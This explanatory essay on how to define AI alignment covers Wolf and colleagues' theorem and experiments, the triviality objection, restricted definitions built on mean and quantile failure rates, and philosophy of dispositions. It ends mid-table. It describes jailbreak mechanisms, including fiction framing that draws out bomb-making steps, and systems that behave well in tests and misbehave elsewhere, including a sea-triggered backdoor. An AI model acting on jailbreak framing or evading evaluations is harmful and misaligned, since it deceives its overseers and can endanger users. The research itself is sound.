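# Defining AI alignment over natural or deployment contexts

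## Why a definition over every context calls every model misaligned

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. An aligned system is one that behaves this way. Since the same system can behave well on one input and badly on the next, people who call a system aligned mean that it behaves well over some range of inputs, but they often don't state the range. If the range is every possible input, then probably no large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and software agents, counts as aligned.

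### What a language model does with a context

A language model's context is all the text it receives before it responds, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user attaches, and the results of tools such as web search. Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) writes this as $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$, the probability of token $t_i$ given all the tokens before it. To produce a full response, a program repeatedly picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This process is called sampling.

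A model therefore has a distribution of responses to a context, some likely and some very unlikely. Suppose that one in a thousand responses to some question contains dangerous advice. Most people who try the question will see nothing wrong, but a company that answers it a million times will give the advice about a thousand times. The elicitation probability of a behaviour in a context is the chance that one sampled response to that context shows the behaviour.

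Developers build such a model in two stages. They first train a base model, whose only task is to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of the input "The cat sat on the", for which a base model might assign a high probability to "mat". A base model is a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions, as a web page might, and it will continue a rant about as readily as a recipe. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the base model using example answers and human judgements of which of two answers is better. The resulting model answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

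Refusals are brittle. Users have found many jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse.

### The worst-context definition

A model might refuse a thousand direct requests for help with a crime but comply when the same request is framed as fiction. Whether it is aligned depends on whether the fictional requests count. Someone who tested only direct requests would call it aligned, and someone who tried the fictional ones would call it misaligned, even if they agreed about every response. A definition of alignment cannot resolve this disagreement unless it specifies which contexts it covers.

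The strictest way to fill the gap is what we can call the worst-context definition: a model is aligned only if it misbehaves in no possible context. To put this in symbols, let $M$ be a model, $x$ a context and $y$ a response, and let $b(x,y)=1$ if $y$ would be misbehaviour in $x$ and $0$ otherwise. The elicitation probability is

$$q_M(x) = \Pr_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,b(x,y)=1\,\right],$$

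and on the worst-context definition $M$ is aligned only if

$$q_M(x) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is the set of all possible contexts and $\tau$ is a tolerance, zero on the strictest reading. One context above the tolerance is enough to fail the model, however strange the context and however well the model does elsewhere.

A decent reason to want a definition this strong is that it covers inputs the model may one day meet but nobody thought to test, which a definition over typical inputs may miss. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's notion of a "fully aligned" system also covers all inputs, though he counts only misbehaviour that comes from faults in the system's objectives.

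But $X$ is very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ contexts of exactly 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish that no user will ever type. Under the definition, misbehaving in any one of them makes a model misaligned. This leads to the triviality objection that every language model will misbehave in some context in $X$, so a worst-context definition calls them all misaligned and cannot distinguish between them.

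### A theorem behind the objection

The best-known formal version comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They ask whether a prompt can always bring out a behaviour that training has made rare, and how long the prompt has to be. In their main theorem, the prompt is the whole context. In an example from their conference slides, an aligned model refuses to help build a bomb, but starts giving the first step when the user asks it to complete a story in which Alice has just agreed to list the steps for Bob.

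Their framework uses a function $B$ to score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some dimension such as politeness. It defines $B_{\mathbb{P}}(s)$ as the average score of the next sentence that the model $\mathbb{P}$ produces after the prompt $s$. If every sentence scored either −1 or +1, an average of −0.9 would mean a 95% probability of eliciting a sentence that scores −1.

The central assumption is that one can write the model as a mixture of two others:

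$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+ .$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any input. This is like tossing a very biased coin once at the start to decide whether a decent author or a nasty one writes all the text. Good post-training makes $\alpha$ tiny.

A second number, $\beta$, measures how easy it is to tell the two components apart. Suppose the ill-behaved component writes a series of sentences, and we compare the probabilities that the two components give to each new sentence. The logarithm of the ratio measures how much evidence the sentence gives about which component wrote it, and $\beta$ is a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence (technically, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the components). The bound must hold no matter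 how many sentences came before. The third number, $\gamma$, is a negative upper bound on the ill-behaved component's average score for any prompt.

Given all this, Theorem 1 guarantees that for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that pushes the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

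The proof is mostly Bayes' rule. Once the model has received a prompt $s$, the odds that it is continuing as the ill-behaved component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)} .$$

Post-training has made the first factor, the starting odds, very small, but whoever writes the prompt controls the second. If an attacker fills the prompt with sentences that the ill-behaved component would write, each sentence adds at least $\beta$ on average to the logarithm of the odds, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Since the average over such prompts reaches $\beta$ per sentence, at least one of them must reach it too. Wolf and colleagues show that once $\mathbb{P}_+(s)/\mathbb{P}_-(s)$ falls below $\alpha\epsilon/4$, the average score of the whole model is within $\epsilon$ of the ill-behaved component's.

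Some illustrative numbers help. Take $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, with natural logarithms. The three terms are 13.8, 2.3 and 1.4, which makes 17.5, so a prompt of 18 sentences is enough. If each sentence contributes exactly $\beta$, the weight of the ill-behaved component goes from one in a million to about 0.015% after five sentences, 2% after ten, 55% after fourteen and 98.5% after eighteen. For most of its length the prompt seems to achieve nothing, and then the model turns over within a few sentences. (A stronger result in an appendix, on which most sampled prompts succeed and not merely one, needs at least twice the length, about 35 sentences.)

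Reducing $\alpha$ gives developers little protection, because the length of the guaranteed prompt grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Cutting $\alpha$ by a further factor of a million, to $10^{-12}$, lengthens that prompt only from 17.5 sentences to 31.3. Other defences also make the attacker write more without making the model immune. If the developer samples $n$ responses and shows the user only the best, the bound grows by $\log n/\beta$, which is under five sentences for a hundred samples and $\beta = 1$. Putting well-behaved text before the attacker's prompt raises the required length in proportion to the amount of that text. The model's own refusals in a conversation have the same effect, because they become part of the context and lower the odds of bad behaviour.

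Wolf and colleagues also tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model that Meta released in 2023. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama to behave badly and sampled prompts from it. The chat model's behaviour collapsed after roughly three sentences. Across their experiments they estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20, which would put the bound at about one to seven sentences for $\epsilon = 0.1$. The copy is only a stand-in for the component in the theorem, and the behaviours they tested, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, are mild compared with those that worry people most. Still, the experiment suggests that the mechanism was real in at least one model of that generation.

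### How much the assumptions carry

Critics of the theorem object that its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The theorem assumes that the model contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt, and that more text always gives more evidence about which component is producing it. Critics say that, under these assumptions, it is hardly surprising that enough text brings out the bad component.

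Any model's distribution can be written as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, since, as Wolf and colleagues point out, training text comes from many sources that can be sorted into two groups and summed. But the theorem also needs further conditions on $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and those can fail. Suppose the well-behaved component was trained on many transcripts in which a user pastes in pages of abuse and the assistant politely declines to join in. It then assigns the user's abusive text about the same probability as the ill-behaved component does. The abusive sentences therefore carry almost no evidence about which component is producing the text, the odds barely change, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Wolf and colleagues can relax the condition somewhat, allowing the evidence per sentence to shrink as a power of the prompt's length, but they cannot drop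 it. They leave the question of how far real models decompose in this way to future work.

Later papers sometimes cite this theorem without its conditions. For example, *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for testing groups of AI agents over long periods, cites Wolf and colleagues for a proof that bounded-length adversarial prompts can elicit any behaviour that has positive probability in the base model. An argument that uses the theorem to dismiss worst-context definitions needs to include the conditions.

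### Behaviours with zero probability

The theorem also needs $\alpha > 0$. If the ill-behaved component has a weight of exactly zero, no prompt can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it.

Ordinary training probably can't reduce a model's chance of misbehaving to exactly zero. The last step in a standard language model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every finite string of tokens has some positive probability in every context. In any context where some possible response would be misbehaviour, the model therefore has a positive chance of giving it, even without an attacker. This means that every standard language model fails the strictest worst-context definition, the one with $\tau = 0$. But a chance of one in $10^{200}$ is of no practical interest, and it doesn't establish the coherent ill-behaved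 component that Wolf and colleagues need, which is much more than a stray bad string. A worst-context definition worth debating has to tolerate some small probability of misbehaviour, and the absence of zeros doesn't show that any model fails a definition of that kind.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that much post-training preserves support, meaning that it can make a previously possible response less likely but never impossible. They also tested a range of current models with adversarial prompts, using filters with limited computing budgets. Larger budgets lowered the rate of harmful output, but for every model and every type of filter the rate levelled off above zero. Part of the remaining rate may be an artefact of the labelling, because they identified harmful output by keywords, and a keyword rule can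 mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

A perfect filter would reduce the chance of harmful output to exactly zero, but it may not be possible to build one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a cryptography-style proof that, for certain models, no filter running much faster than the model can reject every harmful prompt. The proof constructs these models for the purpose, so it rules out a general method for building fast, perfect filters but leaves open how well a filter might work for a given commercial model.

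### Versions without the mixture

Alignment researchers also make the triviality objection informally, without relying on Wolf and colleagues' work. They argue that enough optimisation over the input, either the tokens or the numerical vectors that represent them inside the model, can get a language model to say almost anything. If a single context that leads to a bad output is enough to make a model misaligned, then solving alignment in this sense seems a meaningless goal.

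Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, express this idea mathematically without relying on a mixture. A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. They prove that GPT-style transformers, the design behind most language models, are surjective for all parameter settings except a set of measure zero, so a trained model that wasn't surjective would be a rare exception. A standard building block, which computes $f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$, shows roughly why. The normalisation $\mathrm{LN}$ keeps its result within a fixed size, so the first term can shift the output by only a limited amount, while the second term is $x$ itself. As $x$ ranges over the whole space, the sum also covers the whole space.

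This result leaves the matter open for two reasons. The inputs are continuous vectors, most of which correspond to no actual text, so a user at a keyboard may have no way to enter the one that works. The proof also shows only that an input exists, not that anyone could find it, a limit that Jiang and Haghtalab stress.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in another model. The prompts were ordinary readable text, and they succeeded on every item in a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. These results cover particular models and behaviours, so a claim about every model has to extrapolate from them.

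Other impossibility arguments also rest on assumptions. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide a prompt into a concept (what it is about) and a query (how the user asks), and let the attacker change only the query. They conclude that the usual alignment training cannot prevent jailbreaks, but they assume that such training leaves the harmful responses possible. A critic could reject that assumption as easily as the mixture assumption. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, derives limits for every type of AI system by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems of mathematics can prove.

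These results don't prove the claim that every language model, present and future, has a text prompt of practical length that makes it misbehave. The exact theorems need contestable assumptions or unusual inputs, and the experiments cover only the models that people happened to attack. But the results all support that claim, so the burden of proof is now on anyone who says a model meets the definition. This would also be hard to show. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any finite set of tests is compatible with several hypotheses about a model that agree on everything tested and differ elsewhere, and that this problem is worst when the model can detect signs that it is being tested.

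So the worst-context definition probably classifies every model we have as misaligned, and it would be hard to certify an exception. This is a defect in the definition as well as bad news about the models, because the definition discards useful information. Compare the two models from the worked example, with $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and $\alpha = 10^{-12}$. Before any prompt, the first is a million times more likely than the second to continue as its ill-behaved component, and an attacker has to work considerably harder on the second. A developer choosing between them would want to know that. The worst-context definition classifies both as misaligned, along with a model that insults every user who says hello.

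## Deciding what to restrict and stating the definition

The worst-context definition is strict because it covers every possible context and counts every kind of misbehaviour. Someone who wants a definition that separates good models from bad ones can either count fewer responses as failures, which changes the function $b(x,y)$, or consider fewer contexts, which changes the set $X$.

### Counting only faults in the objectives

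Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, keeps nearly all the contexts but restricts which failures count as misalignment. He considers AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, and calls behaviour their designers didn't intend misaligned only if it arises from problems with those objectives. Suppose designers build a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly expected a share price to rise. It was trying to do what they wanted, so its behaviour was unintended but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is usually competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than one giving a bad presentation.

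In his terms, a system is fully aligned if it never behaves in a misaligned way on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. This includes even extremely unlikely situations, such as a bridge in Indiana being hit in the same millisecond by a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometre asteroid and a bolt of lightning. "Input" here means only information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, which for a language model means its text. Directly editing the numbers inside the model doesn't count, so a model can be fully aligned even if such edits would make it misbehave, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. A fully aligned system doesn't have to share its designers' values or handle every input well. It can shut itself down or ask a human when it receives something nobody planned for.

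This partly answers the triviality objection. Carlsmith grants that one can always construct an input that leads a system into a mistake, even a catastrophic one, but he doesn't count such mistakes against full alignment. Extremely rare harmful outputs don't count against it either, since a model that produces a harmful sentence once in $10^{200}$ samples is hardly pursuing a bad objective.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The model that gave the first step of building a bomb once the user asked for a story may have been trying to help a novelist and misjudged the request, which would be a failure of competence. Or training may have given it an objective that ranks finishing the story above withholding the instructions, which would be a fault in the objective. The transcript would look the same in either case. Carlsmith says that he has no rigorous account of how to attribute behaviour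 to objectives rather than to other problems, and that if necessary we could talk about unintended or catastrophic behaviour instead of alignment. But doing that while still counting all inputs would bring back the worst-context definition. His definition therefore avoids the objection only to the extent that we can tell the two kinds of fault apart, and with a jailbroken language model we often have to guess.

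Keeping all the inputs also makes failure harder to define. Carlsmith notes that there may be no answer to whether a robot's designers intended it to react in some particular way to an asteroid impact, because asteroid impacts weren't within the scope of what they intended, and that "unwanted" may be a better word than "unintended" in such cases. The problem is worse for most contexts in $X$. For example, it is unclear what a good response to a hundred random tokens would be, and therefore what value $b$ should take for any response to them. A definition over fewer contexts can leave such cases undecided.

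Carlsmith narrows failure a second time when he discusses existential risk, counting only misaligned attempts to gain or keep power. He imagines a system that should supply electricity to two towns but, because of a problem with its objectives, supplies only one during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and may do a lot of harm, but the system isn't seeking power. Narrowing $b$ like this is legitimate when a claim concerns one kind of harm. It also makes the claim easier to satisfy, so whoever makes it should say which failures they left out.

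### Counting only sustained runs of bad output

Another way to narrow what counts as failure is to look only at the model's outputs, which requires no theory of its objectives. This approach came up in an online discussion among alignment researchers about how to find contexts that make a model behave badly. They wanted contexts that reveal something wrong with the model, and most agreed that a search that kept turning up ordinary jailbreaks wouldn't achieve this.

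One participant suggested imagining the space of all inputs coloured red where the model's output is bad, blue where it is good, and grey where it is neither. Since the context grows with every token, a response traces a path through this space. The concerning paths start in one red region, move to another, and never return to blue or grey for long. An AI carrying out a plan to take over would be a special case of this. A single step into the red isn't much of a concern.

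We can make this precise by dividing the output into steps and counting a failure only when at least $k$ steps in a row are bad. Suppose $k = 20$ and two models each have a 10% chance of a bad first step. In the first model, every later step also has a 10% chance of being bad, whatever came before, so the chance that the first twenty steps are all bad is $10^{-20}$. Only the second model has a serious problem, because a bad step is followed by another bad step 95% of the time, which makes the chance $0.1 \times 0.95^{19}$, or about 3.8%.

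Counting only long runs of bad behaviour works well against the version of the triviality objection in which enough optimisation can get a model to say anything. The participant cited an estimate that an attacker who controls the numerical vector at a single input position can dictate about 124 tokens of output, with a success rate of one half. If the model returns to behaving well after those tokens, the attack shows little about the model, and a definition that requires a longer run would exclude it.

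The proposal works less well against the mixture argument of Wolf and colleagues. Once a prompt has brought out the ill-behaved component, the bad sentences it produces become part of the context and, on average, raise the component's weight further. Such a run counts as a failure under the proposal, so a model that fits the argument's assumptions still fails over all contexts. The participant who made the proposal accepted that it might still include jailbreaks.

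Another researcher replied that this was a real gap. They expected that strong jailbreaks could push a model with no bad intent into a sustained run of bad output. Such a run could cause a catastrophe, so we should want to prevent it. But they thought it was still meaningful to say that an AI is unlikely to get into such a run when nobody has chosen the inputs to provoke one. They suggested that a good definition might need conditions on both the inputs and the outputs.

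The reply seems right. A model that drifts into sabotage during routine work can produce the same text as one that an attacker has steered into sabotage, so no condition on the text alone can separate the two cases, which differ in their context.

### The restricted definition

A restricted definition has three parts: a scope, a rule for combining results, and a threshold. Let $S$ be the scope, which is either a set of contexts or a distribution over contexts. Let $A$ be the rule that turns the elicitation probabilities of all the contexts in $S$ into a single number. With $\tau$ as the threshold, the model $M$ is aligned relative to these choices if

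$$A_{x \in S}\left[\,q_M(x)\,\right] \le \tau .$$

The simplest rule is the mean rate. If $D$ is a distribution over contexts, the mean rate is

$$\bar q_M = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,q_M(x)\,\right],$$

which is the chance that one sampled response to one randomly drawn context is misbehaviour. A common context has more influence on the mean than a rare one, and a context that never occurs has none.

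A stricter rule lets any failure decide the matter. Applied to a set of contexts, it takes the highest elicitation probability in the set, $\sup_{x \in S} q_M(x)$, so a single context above $\tau$ fails the model. If the scope is everything that happened in a period of use, with contexts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, we can instead count the failures directly and require

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} b(x_i, y_i) = 0 .$$

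A tail quantile lies between the two. For a share $p$, such as 99.9%, it is

$$Q_p = \min\left\{\, t : \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,q_M(x) \le t\,\right] \ge p \,\right\}.$$

This finds the lowest level that the elicitation probability stays at or below in at least 99.9% of use. It ignores the worst thousandth of use, but within the rest, unlike the mean, it doesn't let many good contexts make up for a bad one.

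The worst-context definition is the special case in which $S$ is the whole of $X$ and any failure counts. Someone who rejects it can change the scope $S$ or the rule, but changing only the rule doesn't help much. A mean that gives every context in $X$ equal weight would almost entirely reflect behavior on gibberish. The scope needs the most thought, and there are three main candidates for it.

The first is the set of inputs the system will actually receive, which is the scope of what Carlsmith calls practical alignment. This scope tracks the harm a system does as closely as a definition can, but nobody knows all of these inputs until the system has been retired. It also makes alignment partly a matter of luck. Two identical copies of a model could differ in practical alignment because one happened to receive a bad input. A copy that nobody ever runs is practically aligned, since it receives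 no inputs to fail on.

The second candidate, a deployment distribution, removes most of the luck. It describes how often each kind of context occurs in use, so it covers contexts that could easily have come up but didn't. One can estimate the mean rate from a sample and apply the estimate to future use, as long as the use stays similar. But someone has to specify the distribution, such as last month's traffic or the traffic expected next year.

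The third candidate is a set of contexts that are plausible according to a base model's probabilities. If any failure is enough to fail the model, a rare context in the set counts as much as a common one. This scope can therefore be much stricter than a distribution while still excluding gibberish.

### One model under several definitions

An invented example shows how much the choices can matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in a million responses to ordinary prompts and in 2% of responses to adversarial prompts, which users write to make it misbehave. One prompt in ten thousand is adversarial. One known string always makes the model misbehave, but nobody ever sends it. The company expects a billion prompts and sets a pass mark of $10^{-5}$.

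The mean rate is

$$0.9999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.0001 \times 0.02 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6},$$

so the model passes, with a rate less than a third of the maximum. Over a billion prompts, this amounts to about 1,000 failures on ordinary prompts and 2,000 on adversarial ones. If even one of the 3,000 comes from a fault in the model's objectives, the model is not practically aligned. The string that nobody sends adds nothing to either figure, but it is enough to fail the model on the worst-context definition.

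| Scope | Rule | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of use | Mean rate | $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | Pass |
| Distribution of use | 99.9% quantile | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ | Pass |
| Distribution of use | 99.999% quantile | $10^{-5}$ | $0.02$ | Fail |
| The billion prompts received | Any failure | $0$ | About 3,000 | Fail |
| All possible contexts | Any failure | $10^{-5}$ | $1$ | Fail |

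If the claim covers a set of plausible contexts, the model passes only if all the adversarial prompts are odd enough to fall outside the set. If any of them falls inside, the model fails, because 2% is far above the pass mark. The unsent string disproves the claim if it is readable English, but not if it is gibberish.

The two quantiles differ because adversarial prompts make up 0.01% of use, which is few enough for the 99.9% quantile to leave them all out but too many for the 99.999% quantile to do so. A company that wanted a good result could report the 99.9% quantile and never mention attackers. The mean includes adversarial prompts, but it doesn't show that two thirds of the failures come from one prompt in ten thousand. A developer would want to know this because it suggests where to work.

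Whether a model is practically aligned also depends on how much people use it. If prompts are independent, a trial with only 1,000 of them has a 99.7% chance of producing no failures. To have even a 95% chance of no failures in a billion prompts, the model would need a mean failure rate of about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, nearly 60,000 times lower than its actual rate. A clean trial is therefore weak evidence of practical alignment in full use, even though the model is the same in both.

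Unlike the worst-context definition, the mean rate distinguishes this model from one that insults everyone who says hello, and it ranks the models that pass. But a pass at $10^{-5}$ allows up to 10,000 failures in a billion prompts. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the failures are, but a mean rate counts a rude remark the same as working instructions for a weapon unless failures are weighted by harm.

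### Why practical alignment may not be enough

Carlsmith writes that, in the end, "it's practical alignment that we care about". A system causes harm only on the inputs it receives, so a flaw that none of them triggers harms nobody. He still wants full alignment where we can get it, and his reasons help show what a restricted claim gives up.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the problem of keeping a system from seeking power into two tasks. Designers must make the system's objectives safe on some set of inputs, and then they and other decision-makers must ensure it receives only those inputs. The larger the set, the less safety depends on the second task. Full alignment removes the second task, so nobody has to predict or control the system's inputs.

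The second task looks very hard for the systems Carlsmith worries about, which outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. The world changes, and the system's own actions can change it. Deployment also changes the system's inputs by giving it more influence than it had in testing, and a sophisticated system might notice this. If such a system has bad objectives, it may have a reason to behave well in tests and wait.

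Carlsmith cites a rudimentary case from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms could replicate, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to pause replication in the test environment and resume it outside. When he randomised the test inputs to make the tests harder to detect, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some escaped deletion. Selection alone, without any planning by the organisms, made the tests misleading about what happened elsewhere.

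Language models can have the same kind of gap without evading anything. Qureshi, describing the work of the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports an experiment that trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model usually behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with food. An evaluator who didn't think to mention the sea would pass this model. The fault would lie in a sample too small or too narrow to represent the scope the evaluator claimed. The restriction to natural contexts would not be at fault, because prompts about the sea are natural.

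Carlsmith also thinks the stakes of error justify a higher standard. Engineers don't build ordinary bridges to survive a nuclear attack, because an attack is so unlikely. But if a laboratory stored an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone, the storage should be able to survive one. He thinks highly capable power-seeking systems are more like the virus than the bridge. He also considers it a red flag about a project if its system would seize power in some possible circumstances, even if the system never receives a dangerous input.

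Carlsmith expects that full alignment, at least in the sense of no power-seeking on any input, would be very difficult. He finds the difficulty of practical alignment harder to judge in the abstract, because it depends on how a system's abilities, objectives and circumstances interact. People routinely rely on something like practical alignment with each other. A company can hire a contractor who cares only about his own income, pay him for his work, and keep him away from the company bank account. This stops working if the contractor is good enough at hacking to reach the account anyway.

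These arguments still allow restricted claims about systems that can do only limited damage and whose mistakes people can see and correct. Restricted claims become weaker as a system gets more capable, because its worst inputs can lead to more harm and its designers are less able to keep those inputs from reaching it. For such a system, a mean failure rate of $10^{-5}$ is useful evidence about ordinary use but doesn't address Carlsmith's main worry.

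### How philosophers handle fragile glass

Outside AI, we often attribute properties to things based on how they would behave in some conditions and not others. A walker who is told that a bridge is stable doesn't feel deceived on learning that soldiers marching in step could bring it down, because both the walker and the speaker had an ordinary crossing on foot in mind. Philosophers call properties like fragility and solubility "dispositions", and they have spent decades trying to specify which conditions count.

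The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out several counterexamples to the obvious account of fragility, that something is fragile if it would break when struck. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break when struck, but it still seems fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask. In the opposite case, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone nearby who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break when struck, but it only mimics fragility.

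Both cases have rough counterparts in AI. A filter that blocks a model's harmful answers works like the packing, so anyone making a claim should say whether it covers the model alone or the model with its filter. A jailbreak is a bit like the man who hates styrofoam, because something outside the thing being tested explains much of the bad result. The comparison is imperfect because the man does the tearing himself, whereas a jailbroken model writes the harmful answer. The model's properties therefore have more to do with the outcome than the dish's do.

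One response to the counterexamples is to specify the conditions more exactly, for example as a drop from one metre onto a surface of a given hardness. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) argue that accounts built on a single conditional of this kind face further problems, including one they call Achilles' heels. A sturdy concrete block might withstand enormous forces but break if it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force. Nobody would call the block fragile just because it would break under those precise conditions. Conversely, a crystal glass may survive one particular kind of drop and still be fragile.

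Their solution is that an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of dropping. A case is a specific way the drop could happen, and which proportion is suitable depends partly on the context of the conversation. This also explains how one object can be more fragile than another, since the more fragile one would break in more of the cases. A single conditional can't explain these differences of degree because it is either true or false.

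A restricted definition of alignment with a mean rate has much the same structure as Manley and Wasserman's account. On the worst-context definition, a model with one jailbreak is misaligned, which is like calling the concrete block fragile because of its one weak corner. On their account, one bad case out of very many doesn't settle whether the block is fragile. This doesn't prove that we should define alignment this way, but it does show that the restriction isn't a special favour to AI companies, since we judge bridges and glasses in the same way.

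Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* raises a difficulty that applies almost unchanged to language models. She imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking each time it is dropped. It is surely fragile, but we can't say of any case that it would break, only that it probably would. The account could instead require a high probability of breaking in many of the cases, but it would then need two cut-offs, one for the probability and one for the number of cases. Vetter prefers to specify each case in enough detail to include the outcome, and then to count the cases in which the object breaks.

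For a language model, each of Vetter's cases would be a context paired with a sampled response, and counting the bad pairs, weighted by how often they occur, gives the mean rate. The repair with two cut-offs resembles the tail quantile, which needs both $p$ and $\tau$. Vetter argues that we should prefer the simpler account unless the extra structure explains something. It does in the running example, because comparing quantiles reveals that a few prompts are far more dangerous than the rest, which the mean can't show. Her simplicity argument has some force for deciding what "aligned" means, but when reporting on a model it is better to give both the mean rate and the tail quantile.

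One criticism of the proportion account, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is very hard to say what a proportion of all possible cases is, since there are infinitely many and some surely matter more than others. This is easier for a deployed language model, because records of use show how often each kind of context occurs, and those frequencies can serve as weights. But no such records exist for a use that hasn't begun. Frequencies are also a poor guide when someone chooses the cases deliberately. A block with a weak corner might break in only one random drop in a trillion, but a person who knows about the corner can make it break every time.

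Another approach to fragility keeps the single conditional and adds a clause about normality. It defines a fragile glass as one that would break if struck under standard conditions. The difficulty is defining standard conditions without relying on the notion of fragility. If conditions are standard only when nothing stops a fragile glass from breaking, the account amounts to little more than the claim that the glass would break unless it didn't, which is true of everything.

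The same thing can happen to a claim that a model is aligned in natural contexts. A tester might find a prompt that makes the model misbehave, and the developer might reply that no natural prompt would look like that. If the developer has no other reason for calling the prompt unnatural, no evidence can count against the claim, and every model would qualify as aligned. This would be the reverse of the triviality objection, in which no model qualifies. To avoid it, the developer has to fix the scope before testing, using a criterion that doesn't depend on how the model under test responds.

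## Using a base model to decide which contexts are plausible

A base model can supply a criterion for plausibility that doesn't depend on how the model under test responds, because it gives every context a probability that a developer can compute before testing. *Eliciting bad contexts*, the post that prompted the discussion of red and blue regions, argues that there is a sensible notion of a bad context that isn't a jailbreak, though it is subtle to define. One reply suggested restricting the search to plausible inputs, judged for example by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text.

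This would remove most of $X$, since nearly all of it is gibberish. In *ContextBench*, a set of 715 tasks for testing methods that rewrite contexts, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) argue that fluent contexts also matter because they are more likely to occur in deployment, are harder to detect, and reveal more about why a model misbehaves. But "plausible according to a base model" can mean several things, and some of the obvious readings give absurd results.

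### From log-probability to perplexity

The log-probability of a context is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it. For a context $x$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{base}}(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that the model expected with a probability of 5% costs 3 nats, and one picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 costs about 11.5. Dividing the total cost by the number of tokens gives the average cost per token, also called the cross-entropy:

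$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\log p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

Perplexity is $e^{\ell(x)}$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. If $\ell(x)$ is 3 nats per token for ordinary text and 11 for gibberish, their perplexities are about 20 and 60,000.

The simplest test would admit every context whose total probability is above some threshold. It fails because every token lowers the total, so the test mostly measures length. An ordinary message of 200 tokens has a negative log-probability of 600 nats, while 20 tokens of gibberish have only 220, so the gibberish is more probable by a factor of $e^{380}$, or about $10^{165}$. Any threshold that excluded it would also exclude ordinary messages longer than about 73 tokens.

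Averaging over tokens fixes this but lets gibberish hide in long texts. If a 2,000-token document contains a 20-token stretch at 11 nats and the rest costs 3, the average is

$$\frac{1980 \times 3 + 20 \times 11}{2000} = 3.08.$$

No reasonable threshold would catch a rise from 3 to 3.08. A better test slides a window of $k$ tokens along the text and takes the highest average that it finds:

$$\ell_k(x) = \max_j \; -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=j}^{j+k-1} \log p_{\text{base}}(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

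| Text | Tokens | Total cost (nats) | Average per token | Worst 20-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
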